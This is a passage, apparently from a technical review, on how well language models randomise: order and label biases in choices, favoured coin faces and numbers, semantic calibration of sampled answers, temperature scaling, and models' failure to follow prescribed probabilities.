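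The other models did almost the same. Qwen3.8 chose the first-listed action in 1,432 of 1,440 replies and Nemotron in 1,438. The three commercial models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies.

A chi-square test can detect this problem by checking whether the replies to all 12 versions could come from a single probability. Foster applied the test to immediate answers at k = 4 and k = 8, for every combination of open-weight model, prize size and player. It rejected a single probability in 35 of 36 cases.

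A simpler check is to measure each version's distance from 50% before averaging. For Gemma 4 at k = 2, this average distance is 50 points, the maximum, while the pooled share's distance is 0. With 40 replies per version, sampling noise alone would produce an average distance of about 6 points.

Label biases can cancel out in the same way. When Nemotron answered immediately in the game, it chose the first-listed letter 49.9% of the time, which suggests no order bias. But when the options were W and Z, it chose W only 26% of the time. Each letter stood for each action equally often, so this preference had almost no effect on the pooled share of either action.

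When prompts prescribed even odds, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the second option listed in about two thirds of replies. The overall average does not show this bias, because Gemini chose the letter that the instruction named first in 51% of replies. That share was 35% when the letter was also listed first and 67% when it was listed second. These two figures rest on only 60 replies each, with a margin of about 12 points, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Gemini had almost always chosen the first option as Row at k = 2, so an order bias measured on one task may reverse on another.

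Counterbalancing stops labels and listing order from distorting the average, which helps a researcher measure how a model responds to payoffs. But the researcher has to analyze each version separately to find out whether the model chooses at random.

### Counting replies or reading token probabilities

If the answer is one token long and the service returns token probabilities, a researcher can measure the bias with a single call instead of sampling thousands of replies. For each answer, the researcher adds the probabilities of the digit and its variants, such as the digit with a leading space, then rescales the two totals to sum to 1. The result has no sampling error, but it applies only to that prompt, so each listing order, label pair and paraphrase needs its own call.

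Jang and colleagues read GPT-4o's probabilities from a list of the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If an option is missing from the list, researchers learn only an upper limit for its probability.

Arabi and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, before giving it any extra training. They calculated its exact probabilities for 27 target distributions with at most 12 outcomes each. The median TV from the targets was 0.37. The calculation involves no random draws, so there is no noise floor to subtract, and the whole error comes from the model's probabilities.

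Some services do not return token probabilities, and in some replies the probabilities are misleading. The first token may be "I" or "Sure" instead of a digit, two longer answers may begin with the same token, or the model may have already chosen an answer in its reasoning. Gu and colleagues avoided the last problem by switching off reasoning and reading the probabilities for the first token of a direct answer. This is a valid measure of direct answers, but the model may behave differently when it reasons.

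In Foster's results, Nemotron chose the first-listed letter in 49.9% of immediate answers and 81.9% of answers after reasoning, across all versions of the game. Someone who read only the probabilities of its immediate answers would have missed this order bias. Gemma 4's share fell from 78.4% to 65.7% after reasoning.

For a model that reasons, a researcher can count final answers or average the probabilities over many traces, as Sun and Zhang do. For direct answers, a researcher can check the count against the model's probabilities. At T = 1 without truncation, an answer's share of 400 replies should usually fall within five percentage points of its probability. A larger gap suggests an undisclosed sampler setting, a mistake in sorting the replies or a form of the answer missing from the total.

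### Coin faces, numbers and words that models favour

Van Koevering and Kleinberg's coin-flip study tested older models, such as GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. When asked to flip a fair coin at T = 1, Gemma, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 always answered heads. GPT-3.5 answered heads 90% of the time, GPT-4 89% and Qwen 81%. Across temperatures from 0 to 1, Llama 3 produced 660 heads in a row.

People also favour heads. Van Koevering and Kleinberg cite a 2014 study by Bar-Hillel and colleagues in which over 80% of the coin sequences that people made up began with heads. The closest comparison is the first flip in a sequence made up by a model. When asked for 20 fair coin flips at T = 1, the models began with heads between 81% and 100% of the time.

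The human study also varied which face the instructions mentioned first, and Van Koevering and Kleinberg did the same with models at T = 1.5. The method from the 0-or-1 example can also split their shares into label and order biases. A negative order bias means the model favoured the face mentioned second.

| | Heads, when mentioned first | Heads, when mentioned second | Bias towards heads | Order bias |
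|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 67% | 27 points | 10 points |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 90% | 37 points | −3 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 50% | 13 points | 13 points |
| Llama 3 | 50% | 80% | 15 points | −15 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 61% | 58% | 10 points | 2 points |
| Gemma 2 | 79% | 94% | 36 points | −7 points |
| Qwen 2 | 47% | 91% | 19 points | −22 points |

All six models and the human participants favoured heads on average, but their order biases differed in direction. Only GPT-3.5 had an order bias close to the human one in size and direction. Using a single listing order can mislead. A researcher who always mentioned heads first would have found shares of 50% for Llama 3 and 47% for Qwen 2 and concluded that both models were nearly fair.

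Jang and colleagues later tested several kinds of random choice on GPT-4o, with 200 calls for each. GPT-4o answered heads in 85% of coin flips. In a separate fair-coin test, it gave one face in 97.5% of replies, so the size of the bias depends on the test even for the same model and the same kind of choice. Of the five other models given the second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same face every time, and Gemini 3 Flash gave one face in 55.5% of replies. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven, so the test does not establish a bias for Gemini 3 Flash.

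GPT-4o's choices of numbers were more concentrated. It gave 7 in 97% of calls when asked for a random integer from 1 to 10, and 42 in 78% of calls when the range was 1 to 100. In the larger range it used only 15 different numbers, whereas a perfect sampler would use about 87 in 200 draws. Because it never gave the other 85 numbers, the TV is at least 0.85. Subtracting the noise floor of 0.27 leaves an excess TV of at least 0.58.

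The preference for 42 does not fully explain this result, because GPT-4o favoured another number when its favourite was excluded. When Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42, it complied every time but gave 37 in 52% of calls. When they excluded 7 from the shorter range, it gave 3 in 71% of calls.

The most common number differs between models. When picking a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in all 200 calls, Llama 3.3 gave 53 in 89% and Gemini 3 Flash gave 42 in 91%. GPT-5.4 came closest to an even spread, with 59 different numbers and its most common, 73, making up 11% of replies. With perfectly even sampling, the most common number would typically make up only about 3% of 200 replies.

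Gu and colleagues also found that 7 and 42 were frequent answers, and suggest this is because these numbers are common in the training text. This is plausible for 42, a famous joke answer from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, but they did not check how often the numbers appear in the training text.

Yang and Zhang told five models to choose between two answers, giving each a 50% probability. They tested 11 pairs, including 0 and 1, in both listing orders. Every model except Qwen 3 clearly favoured 1 over 0. The prompt described the choice as a "biased coin" even though the odds were equal, which may have encouraged uneven answers. It also specified the odds, so the result may not apply to a plain "guess 0 or 1" prompt.

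Preferences in the other pairs varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" in 98% of replies, averaged over both word orders, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured "moon". Both preferred "human" to "alien". For "cat" and "dog", Gemini mostly chose whichever word came first. Qwen 3 favoured the first word in every pair except "day" and "night", where it favoured "day" in either position. These preferences were weak compared with the effect of the instruction, since Gemini stopped choosing a word when its prescribed probability was lowered to 49%.

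Yang and Zhang summarised the effect of listing order by picking one word from each pair and counting how often Gemini gave it. Gemini gave these words in 75.5% of replies when they were listed first and 62.6% when they were listed second, an order bias of about 6.5 points. The same figures give a label bias of 19 points, but that number means little because it depends on which word of each pair the researchers picked. Preferences for different words can also cancel out in the average, so label biases are best reported separately for each pair.

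Order effects also occur in longer lists. Gu and colleagues asked models to choose uniformly from "left, right, up, down, fire", and the models favoured "up". When the order changed to "up, down, left, right, fire", they favoured "left" and "right". The third option was popular in both lists. In another test, Gemini models wrote multiple-choice questions and most often put the correct answer at C, the third of four positions.

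These results suggest a preference for the middle of a list, but two orders of five options are too few to separate position from meaning. A fuller test would rotate the list so that each word appears once in every position. Across the five rotations, the most common answer would be whichever word was third if the preference were for the position, or the same word each time if it were for the word itself.

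## When a model is unsure of a fact, do its answers vary in proportion to its uncertainty?

Unlike a request to "guess 0 or 1", a question of fact has a right answer, so researchers can compare how often a model gives an answer with how often such answers are correct. The two rates are close for base models that reply in a word or a sentence. For example, answers that make up about 70% of the samples for a question are correct about 70% of the time. Post-training and step-by-step reasoning often disrupt this match, sometimes making the answers too uniform and sometimes too varied.

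### Why text prediction favours matching

Log loss is the usual name for a base model's training penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the next token. Suppose answer A follows in a share q of comparable texts and answer B follows in the rest. If the model gives A a probability of p, its average loss is

loss = −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is zero only when p = q, so the loss is lowest when the probability equals the share. With q = 0.7, the minimum is 0.61 nats. A model that gave A a probability of 99% would average 1.39 nats, because its loss on each text with answer B would be 4.61 nats. At 100%, the average loss would be infinite.

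Scoring by the number of right answers favours a model that always gives the likeliest answer, rather than one that varies its answers in proportion to its uncertainty. If A is right 70% of the time and B the other 30%, a model that always answers A scores 70%, while a model that samples A and B in a 70/30 ratio scores 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

A model is rarely trained on the same question 1,000 times, so the "comparable texts" are mostly different questions on which the model has equally good clues. Suppose 1,000 texts each compare the latitudes of a different pair of cities, and the model's clues favour the right city in 700 of them. If nothing distinguishes those 700 from the other 300, the model minimizes its loss by giving the favoured city a probability of 70% every time, which makes its probabilities calibrated.

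The outcome is different when the texts are wrong. If 70% of writers repeat a misconception, the loss is lowest when the model gives the misconception a probability of 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, though they did not test it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on it. The prompts listed the possible answers, which may have helped, since the models only had to weigh the true answer against the others and did not have to come up with it.

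Matching also explains why a model can be unsure without saying so. People who answer trivia questions in writing seldom say how confident they are, and a base model imitates them. It may write "Boston is farther north" in 70 samples and "Rome is farther north" in 30, without a "probably" in any of them. Each reply is a flat assertion, so a reader has to compare many of them to see the uncertainty.

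### Grouping answers by meaning

Kadavath and colleagues used lettered options because an open answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues used open answers instead, sampling 50 replies to each question at T = 1 and grouping them by meaning. They used simple text matching to find the final answer in short replies and reasoning traces. For full sentences, they used a second language model, Qwen3-14B, to extract the answer. On trivia questions, Qwen3-14B also judged whether two answers, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA", meant the same thing.

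Semantic confidence is the share of replies in the largest group. If 35 of 50 replies name Canberra as the capital of Australia, 12 name Sydney and 3 name Melbourne, the semantic confidence is 70%, and the model counts as right because the largest group matches the reference answer. A model is semantically calibrated if the largest group is right on about 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is about 70%, and likewise at other confidence levels.

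The questions came from four datasets:

- GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mainly of competition-level maths problems
- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions
- SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

Every prompt began with five worked examples in the style the model had to use for its reply, which was a word or phrase, a complete sentence or, on the maths questions only, a reasoning trace followed by the answer. The study covered 28 base models and more than 30 post-trained ones, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). There were over 650 experiments, each using a different combination of model, style and dataset, with up to 10,000 questions.

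A smoothed version of the expected calibration error summarises each experiment. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of questions with similar confidence. An error of 0.02 means confidence and accuracy differ by about two percentage points on average.

The share of replies in the largest group tends to overstate how often the model would give that answer, a problem that *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analyses in detail. This happens because the same samples determine both which answer is the most common and how common it is, so an answer that comes up unusually often by chance is more likely to be the one measured. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the larger group averages 62% of 10 replies and 56% of 50.

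Wang and colleagues propose picking the top answer from one set of replies and measuring its share in another. This removes the upward bias but introduces a downward one, because the first set sometimes picks an answer that isn't the model's most likely one. By their formulas, with a true split of 52/48 and 50 replies in the first set, the usual one-set method overstates the top answer's share by about 3.9 points, and the two-set method understates it by about 1.6. At 55/45 the errors are 2.0 and 2.4 points, so the two-set method is no longer better, and on lopsided questions both errors vanish. Nakkiran and colleagues used one set of 50, so their confidence figures run a few points high on nearly tied questions.

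### How calibration could arise without training for it

Nothing in a base model's training rewards calibration across whole answers. The loss applies to one token at a time, and the same answer can begin with many different tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a three-step mechanism by which this calibration could still arise, but they have fully proved only the first step.

That first step connects calibration with the loss. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 70% on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. A rule that reduces the top answer's probability to 60% whenever it is 70%, and scales up the rest, would lower the loss from choosing among the answers from 0.696 to 0.673 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no rule of this kind lowers its loss.

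They also prove a version for imperfect models. For log loss, a calibration error of e means that some such rule would reduce the loss by at least 2e² nats. The guaranteed reduction is 0.02 nats for an error of 0.1, close to the figure in the example, but only 0.0008 nats for an error of 0.02, so the incentive to remove small errors is weak.

The second step assumes that a base model has already learned any easy adjustment that would lower its loss, since it was trained to lower that loss on an enormous amount of text. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a partial justification by Błasiok and colleagues, who proved that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, applying them to the best network of a slightly larger size barely lowers its loss. The theorem applies to the best possible network, which training a real language model may not produce. The argument also requires the test questions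 to resemble the training text.

The remaining step asks when such a rule is easy to learn. A model can't turn down "Boston" as a whole, since it only controls the next token. It has to shift the odds from the first word onwards, and the right shift depends on how likely each word is to lead to Boston. Take a model whose reply can start in three ways:

| First word | Probability now | Chance that the reply will name Boston | Probability after the adjustment |
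|---|---|---|---|
| "Boston" | 40% | 100% | 34.3% |
| "The" | 50% | 60% | 52.4% |
| "Rome" | 10% | 0% | 13.3% |

At present the model answers Boston 70% of the time (40% + 0.6 × 50%). To bring this down to 60%, it must multiply the odds of Boston by 0.643. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the factor for each next token, which in this case is

factor = 1 + (0.643 − 1) × g

where g is the chance, after that token, that the reply will name Boston. The factors are 0.643 for "Boston", 0.786 for "The" and 1 for "Rome". Multiplying and rescaling gives the last column. If the reply starts with "The", the same formula lowers the later chance of Boston from 60% to 49%, and the total comes to 60%.

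The model can make this adjustment only if it can estimate g, which means predicting its own answer before writing it. It doesn't need to know the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network can carry out the rule if these estimates are available. They don't prove that training would produce this addition, and they call the full chain from self-prediction to calibration a conjecture.

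The mechanism leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer immediately, because they can predict their likely answers from the question. Post-training with rewards or preferences may break calibration, since the argument depends on log loss. Reasoning may break it too, because a model usually cannot predict its final answer to a hard maths problem before working through the steps.

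### What the experiments found

On all four datasets, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they replied with a word or a sentence. Size made no visible difference, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of lettered answer options, so the two results don't conflict.

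The errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show the pattern:

| Model and reply style | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, word or phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, reasoning | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, word or phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
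| Post-trained, reasoning | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

The base models' calibration errors of two or three points are small on problems this hard. A model can have a low calibration error without solving the problems if it spreads its guesses over many answers and is usually wrong.

Errors near 0.95 are close to the worst possible. An overconfident model's error can't exceed its share of wrong answers, so these post-trained models must have given the same answer to a problem nearly every time and been wrong on about 95% of the problems. The figure may partly reflect the method, because some models, Qwen's in particular, wrote out their reasoning even when told to reply in a word. Nakkiran and colleagues discarded those long replies, so the rest may not be typical. Mistral Large, another post-trained model, had errors between 0.185 and 0.310 on the same dataset across the three styles.

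Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with two assistants built from it. The first had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict example replies using the same log loss as pretraining. The second had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies and does not use log loss on the answers. The base model and the first assistant were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO model was strongly overconfident. This fits the prediction that calibration depends on the type of loss, though the evidence comes from one family of 7-billion-parameter models.

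### Why reasoning changes the result

Base models that reasoned first were poorly calibrated on both maths datasets because they were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality. This can happen when a model's mistakes lead to many different wrong answers. If 60% of its traces reach the right number and the other 40% are spread across different wrong numbers, the most common answer is right on nearly every question, so accuracy is close to 100% while confidence is about 60%.

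In such a case the variation in the answers reflects a real risk of error, since a single sampled reply is wrong 40% of the time. But it greatly overstates the doubt about the most common answer. An operator who samples many traces and takes the majority answer will be right far more than 60% of the time.

Post-trained models with reasoning were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. In the Qwen3 results, reasoning reduced the post-trained models' calibration error from about 0.95 for one-word replies to between 0.10 and 0.15. One reason may be that reasoning makes more answers correct, which limits how overconfident the models can be. So the claim that reasoning breaks calibration applies to base models, which were calibrated without it, but reasoning can help post-trained models that were badly calibrated to begin with.

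Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their explanation more directly. They took Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained a small add-on for each to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the spread of answers that the model would give. When the model reasoned before answering, the add-on still had to predict the final answers without working through the problem. Calibration error was low where the add-on predicted the spread well. Predictions were poor and calibration error was high when models reasoned first, and also when the smallest model replied in sentences. This correlation, across 15 combinations of model size and response style on one dataset, supports the explanation but doesn't rule out that harder tasks independently cause both poor predictions and high calibration error.

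### Evidence from 2026

More recent work uses sampled frequencies to measure confidence, mostly in post-trained models. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), for example, groups 16 replies per question by meaning, so its confidence scores move in steps of about six percentage points. Wang and colleagues measured sampled frequencies for five commercial models, from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral families, on three sets of open questions. The frequencies were usually better calibrated than the confidence the models stated, but this comparison doesn't show that they were well calibrated.

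Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, give a partial counterexample to the idea that post-training destroys calibration. They tested four open-weight assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all trained on human preferences and chosen because they were poorly calibrated. On TriviaQA, the calibration errors of their sampled answers were 0.051 for a version of Llama 3.1, 0.072 for OLMo 2, 0.074 for Mistral and 0.142 for Vicuna. These errors are far below the worst results for post-trained models. They are larger than those in the Qwen3 table for base models that replied with a word or a sentence, although the questions and the exact error measure differ. The counterexample is only partial because the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts that post-training can break calibration but allows for exceptions.

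Jin and colleagues also tested the same four models on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters. Mistral's calibration error was 0.335, more than four times its error on trivia, while Vicuna's was 0.058, less than half its trivia error. A model can therefore look well calibrated on one kind of question and badly calibrated on another.

### Can a higher temperature restore calibration?

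In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined an assistant they had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that rewards replies people prefer. Its probabilities looked very overconfident, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests.

With two options, a temperature of 2.5 lowers a probability of 97% to 80% and one of 99.9% to 94%. The same temperature worked on all three tests, so the training had probably stretched the logit gaps by a similar factor on each. Kadavath and colleagues treated this as a quick experiment on one training method and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could correct.

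They rescaled the probabilities of the answer options, which an observer can do after the model has run. Sampling whole replies at a temperature of 2.5 can also introduce stray tokens into the text.

Later models respond less uniformly. Jin and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of their four assistants in two ways, once on questions like those in the test and once on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and replies. The table shows the calibration errors on multiple-choice questions:

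| Model | No adjustment | Temperature fitted on Alpaca | Temperature fitted on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Tulu) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

A temperature fitted on similar questions brought every model's error below 0.06. A temperature fitted on Alpaca made two of the four models worse and left Mistral badly overconfident. An operator who has a few hundred or thousand questions with known answers from the intended use can therefore fit a temperature that corrects a model of this kind, but shouldn't expect that temperature to work for other uses.

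Xie, Chen and colleagues had found the same difficulty in Meta's Llama 2 assistants in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024). They too fitted a single temperature on general instructions. This reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, only from 0.298 to 0.270. It worked much better for the 13-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, where the error fell from 0.150 to 0.065.

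Xie and colleagues point out that only a small part of any text carries the answer, so a temperature fitted to every word mostly reflects the other words. They instead add a small network that takes the model's internal state as input and sets a separate temperature for each token. It is trained to leave the model confident where its top token is right and to flatten the probabilities where it is wrong. This lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's error on MMLU to 0.125. On TruthfulQA, the error fell from 0.507 to 0.197, compared with 0.492 using a single temperature.

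*BaseCal* (2026) describes another method, DACA, which picks the temperature that brings a post-trained model's probabilities closest to its base model's. DACA doesn't need questions with known answers, but it works mainly for multiple-choice questions, because the two models seldom produce the same tokens in open-ended answers.

None of these methods has been shown to work by changing the sampler settings of a model that reasons at length. They adjust probabilities at known positions, but the probability of a reasoned answer depends on the whole reasoning trace. Many commercial services also don't provide the logits that the methods need.

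### What calibration leaves open about a single question

Repeating one question can't show whether a model is calibrated, so a test has to average over many questions, and errors can cancel out in the average. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on 100 geography questions and 100 history questions, and gets 90 of the geography questions and 50 of the history questions right. It is perfectly calibrated over all 200, but its confidence is 20 points too low on geography and 20 points too high on history. Nakkiran and colleagues found base models calibrated on each of their four datasets separately, so calibration errors on trivia did not simply offset those on maths, but errors could still cancel out within a dataset.

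Two calibrated models can give different probabilities for the same answer. A model with only a vague idea of where cities lie might give Boston 70%, while one with better information gives it 98%, and both may be right as often as their confidence implies. The 70% reflects how well the first model can tell right answers from wrong ones on questions of that sort, so no single probability is correct for every model.

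The test used by Nakkiran and colleagues also covers only the most common answer. Suppose a model gives three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. It passes if the first is right on 70% of such questions, even if the second is right on the other 30% and the third is never right. A stricter standard would require every share to be accurate, but Nakkiran and colleagues consider that too much to expect of language models in general.

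A model's answers can vary for reasons other than uncertainty. When asked to name a composite number below 100, a model could reply 4, 15 or 88 in different conversations and be right each time. Its semantic confidence would be low because the replies differ in meaning. Wang and colleagues note that a model can also give the same wrong answer in every sample. Sampled frequency measures how much a model's replies agree, and testing whether that agreement predicts accuracy requires comparing the replies with known answers.

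## Does a model follow odds that it is told to follow?

Recent models usually fail to follow the odds they are told to follow because they choose the more likely option in nearly every conversation. A few models instead make choices that hardly change when the odds change.

### A step where there should be a slope

Yang and Zhang told models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, and made 100 separate calls for each value of p. If a model followed the instruction, a graph of its share of 1s against p would be a straight diagonal line. Gemini 2.5 Pro's graph instead jumps abruptly at about 50%, and all eight models in the study showed the same jump when p varied between 45% and 55%.

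A model asked to answer "1" 49% of the time therefore answers "0" in nearly every conversation, which gives a TV of about 0.49. Raising p from 49% to 51% should add two 1s to every 100 replies, but it adds almost 100. The correct change in log-odds is 0.08, whereas a jump from 2% to 98% is a change of 7.8.

Yang and Zhang score the shape of the curve by multiplying the area between it and the diagonal by 4. A perfect sampler scores 0 and a perfect step at 50% scores 1. In a version of the test that asked for two answers per call, the first answer scored 0.958. A high score doesn't prove that the curve is a step, because a model that ignored the prompt and answered "1" half the time at every p would also score 1. Its curve would be a flat line at 50%, which encloses the same area as the step.

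With three options, the pattern is less regular. Yang and Zhang reworded the prompt to offer 0, 1 and 2. They fixed the probability of 1 at 40% and varied the probability of 2 from 0% to 60%, leaving the rest for 0. They ran five models 100 times at each setting. A model that always chose the most likely option would switch from 0 to 1 when the probability of 2 passed 20%, and from 1 to 2 when it passed 40%.

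| Prescribed odds of 0, 1 and 2 | Likeliest option | Answers of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40%, 0% | 0 | Nearly always 0 |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 0 | 0 in anything from 0% to 100% of replies, depending on the model |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 1 | Nearly always 1 |
| 10%, 40%, 50% | 2 | Mostly 2, but less regular for Kimi K2 |

At 50/40/10, at least one model never chose option 0, even though it led by ten points. With two options, a two-point lead had been enough to decide the answer. Yang and Zhang suspect a bias against the token 0, the last option in the list, or both. Listing the options in other orders would distinguish between these explanations.

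### Nine probabilities, with labels and order balanced

Foster's two-letter task covers a wider range of odds and balances labels and listing order. It mentions no opponent or prize. The instruction first gives the probability of one letter (the "named letter"), then that of the other. The named letter's probability takes nine values from 1% to 99%.

The three open-weight models did the task in two ways, either replying with only a letter or reasoning step by step first. The three commercial models always reasoned first and gave 120 replies at each probability. In this part of the study, the models had no random-number tool and no record of earlier choices. The table gives the open-weight models' shares for the named letter at a temperature of 1.

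| Prescribed | Qwen3.8, immediate | Gemma 4, immediate | Nemotron, immediate | Qwen3.8, reasoning | Gemma 4, reasoning | Nemotron, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.3% | 0% | 55.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 11.9% | 0% | 64.6% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 25% | 20.6% | 0% | 68.8% | 0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| 33.3% | 30.8% | 0% | 70.6% | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 66.5% | 75.2% | 81.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% | 89.6% |
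| 66.7% | 88.5% | 100% | 88.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| 75% | 89.4% | 100% | 89.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 89.4% | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 96.9% | 100% | 89.2% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Mean error, in points | 9.1 | 18.2 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 17.6 | 18.7 |

Like the open-weight models with reasoning, the commercial models almost always chose the likelier letter. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose it in all 960 of their replies to prompts with unequal odds. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter 6 times in 960, while a model that followed the odds exactly would choose it about 166 times.

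A model that maximises always chooses the likelier letter, which produces errors of 1, 10, 25 and 33.3 points, each at two of the nine probabilities. Its mean error over all nine is 15.4 points even if it splits its answers exactly evenly at 50%. Any error beyond that comes from the prompts with even odds, where neither letter is likelier and label or order preferences decide the answer. Gemini's mean error was 15.5 points and GPT-6 Luna's was 18.7, but both maximised at unequal odds. The difference arose because Luna chose the named letter in 84% of replies at even odds and Gemini in 51%, so Gemini's lower error doesn't show that it samples better.

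A fair coin that ignored the prompt would have a mean error of 29.0 points, almost twice that of a perfect maximiser, because most of the nine probabilities are far from 50%. The measure therefore gives a completely predictable model a better score than a completely random one. It is also lenient at extreme probabilities. A perfect sampler told to choose a letter 99% of the time would have about a 30% chance of choosing it in all 120 replies, so 120 replies cannot reliably distinguish it from a maximiser.

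### Too extreme or barely responsive

Gemma 4's immediate answers are always on the correct side of 50%, so the model must have extracted from the prompt which letter was likelier. But its probabilities are far too extreme. GPT-4o makes the same kind of error, with a gap of 14.75 nats at prescribed odds of 70/30.

In Nemotron's immediate answers, the named letter's share rose by only 34 points as its prescribed probability rose from 1% to 99%. A perfect sampler's share would have risen by 98 points. Nemotron preferred the named letter even when its prescribed probability was 1%. Maximising cannot explain this, because a maximiser would have chosen the other letter, which had a probability of 99%.

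Rewording the instruction without changing the odds shows how little the odds mattered. When the letters are J and F, "Choose J with probability 1% and the other letter with probability 99%" prescribes the same odds as "Choose F with probability 99% and the other letter with probability 1%". Based on the pooled shares, Nemotron would choose the 1% letter in about 56% of replies to the first wording and 11% of replies to the second. Gemma 4 would choose it in 0% of replies to both, which is consistent but wrong.

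Listing order also affected Nemotron's choices. At a prescribed probability of 1%, it chose the named letter in 37.5% of replies when that letter was listed first and 73.8% when it was listed second. The share rose with the prescribed probability in both orders, but the letter's position had about as much influence as the odds did.

Qwen3.8 falls between the two. Its immediate answers were within five points of the target at 25% and 33.3%, but it chose the named letter far too often at 66.7% and 75%. It also chose that letter more often at a prescribed 1% than at 10%, a difference too large for chance to explain easily. It gave the less likely letter too often at some probabilities and too rarely at others. These errors largely offset each other, so over all the unequal splits it gave the less likely letter in 14.7% of replies, close to the correct 17.3%.

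Testing a single probability can hide these failures. Nemotron chose the named letter in 89.4% of replies at a prescribed 75%, 90.4% at 90% and 89.2% at 99%, so its close match at 90% is a coincidence. To show that a model follows odds, a researcher has to change the odds and check that the answers change by the right amount.

### What reasoning changes

Reasoning made every open-weight model in Foster's task choose the more likely letter almost every time. A perfect sampler would choose the less likely letter about 666 times in 3,840 replies. With reasoning, Qwen3.8 went from about 560 such choices to none, and its mean error rose from 9.1 to 18.4 points. Nemotron went from 1,450 to 46.

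Nemotron's mean error fell at the same time, from 29.8 to 18.7 points. Reasoning made the model take the odds into account, which corrected its preference for the named letter. But it also removed nearly all the variation from the answers, which replaced one failure with the other. Gemma 4 was already maximising, and its error hardly changed.

The reasoning traces give some clues to how this happens. Foster searched them for phrases that mention a random device, say that the model cannot randomise, or report the result of an imagined draw. In such a draw, the model might "roll" a number and use it to pick a letter.

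| Model | Mentions a random device | States that it cannot randomise | Reports an imagined outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 69.0% | 67.7% | 16.4% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7% | 5.2% | 64.5% |
| Nemotron | 100% | 88.1% | 82.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 42% | 45% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 0% | 36% |

A match shows that a trace contains such a phrase, but not that the phrase determined the answer. For the commercial models, the search covered only the providers' summaries of the reasoning. Foster also chose the phrases after reading some replies.

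Nearly two thirds of Gemma 4's traces matched the pattern for an imagined draw, but its final answer was never the less likely letter. Even if those traces were concentrated on the most lopsided odds, fair draws would have produced the less likely letter about 200 times.

A preference for certain numbers could explain this. Suppose a model told to choose J with probability 25% imagines a number from 1 to 100 and picks J if the number is 25 or lower. If it always imagines 42, it will always pick the other letter, but it will always pick J if the prescribed probability is 75%. Any favourite number between 34 and 66 would select the likelier letter at all eight of Foster's unequal splits. A favourite of 42 would also select the named letter at 50%, and five of the six models did favour that letter when they reasoned. This explanation is a conjecture, because Foster counted the imagined outcomes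 without classifying them.

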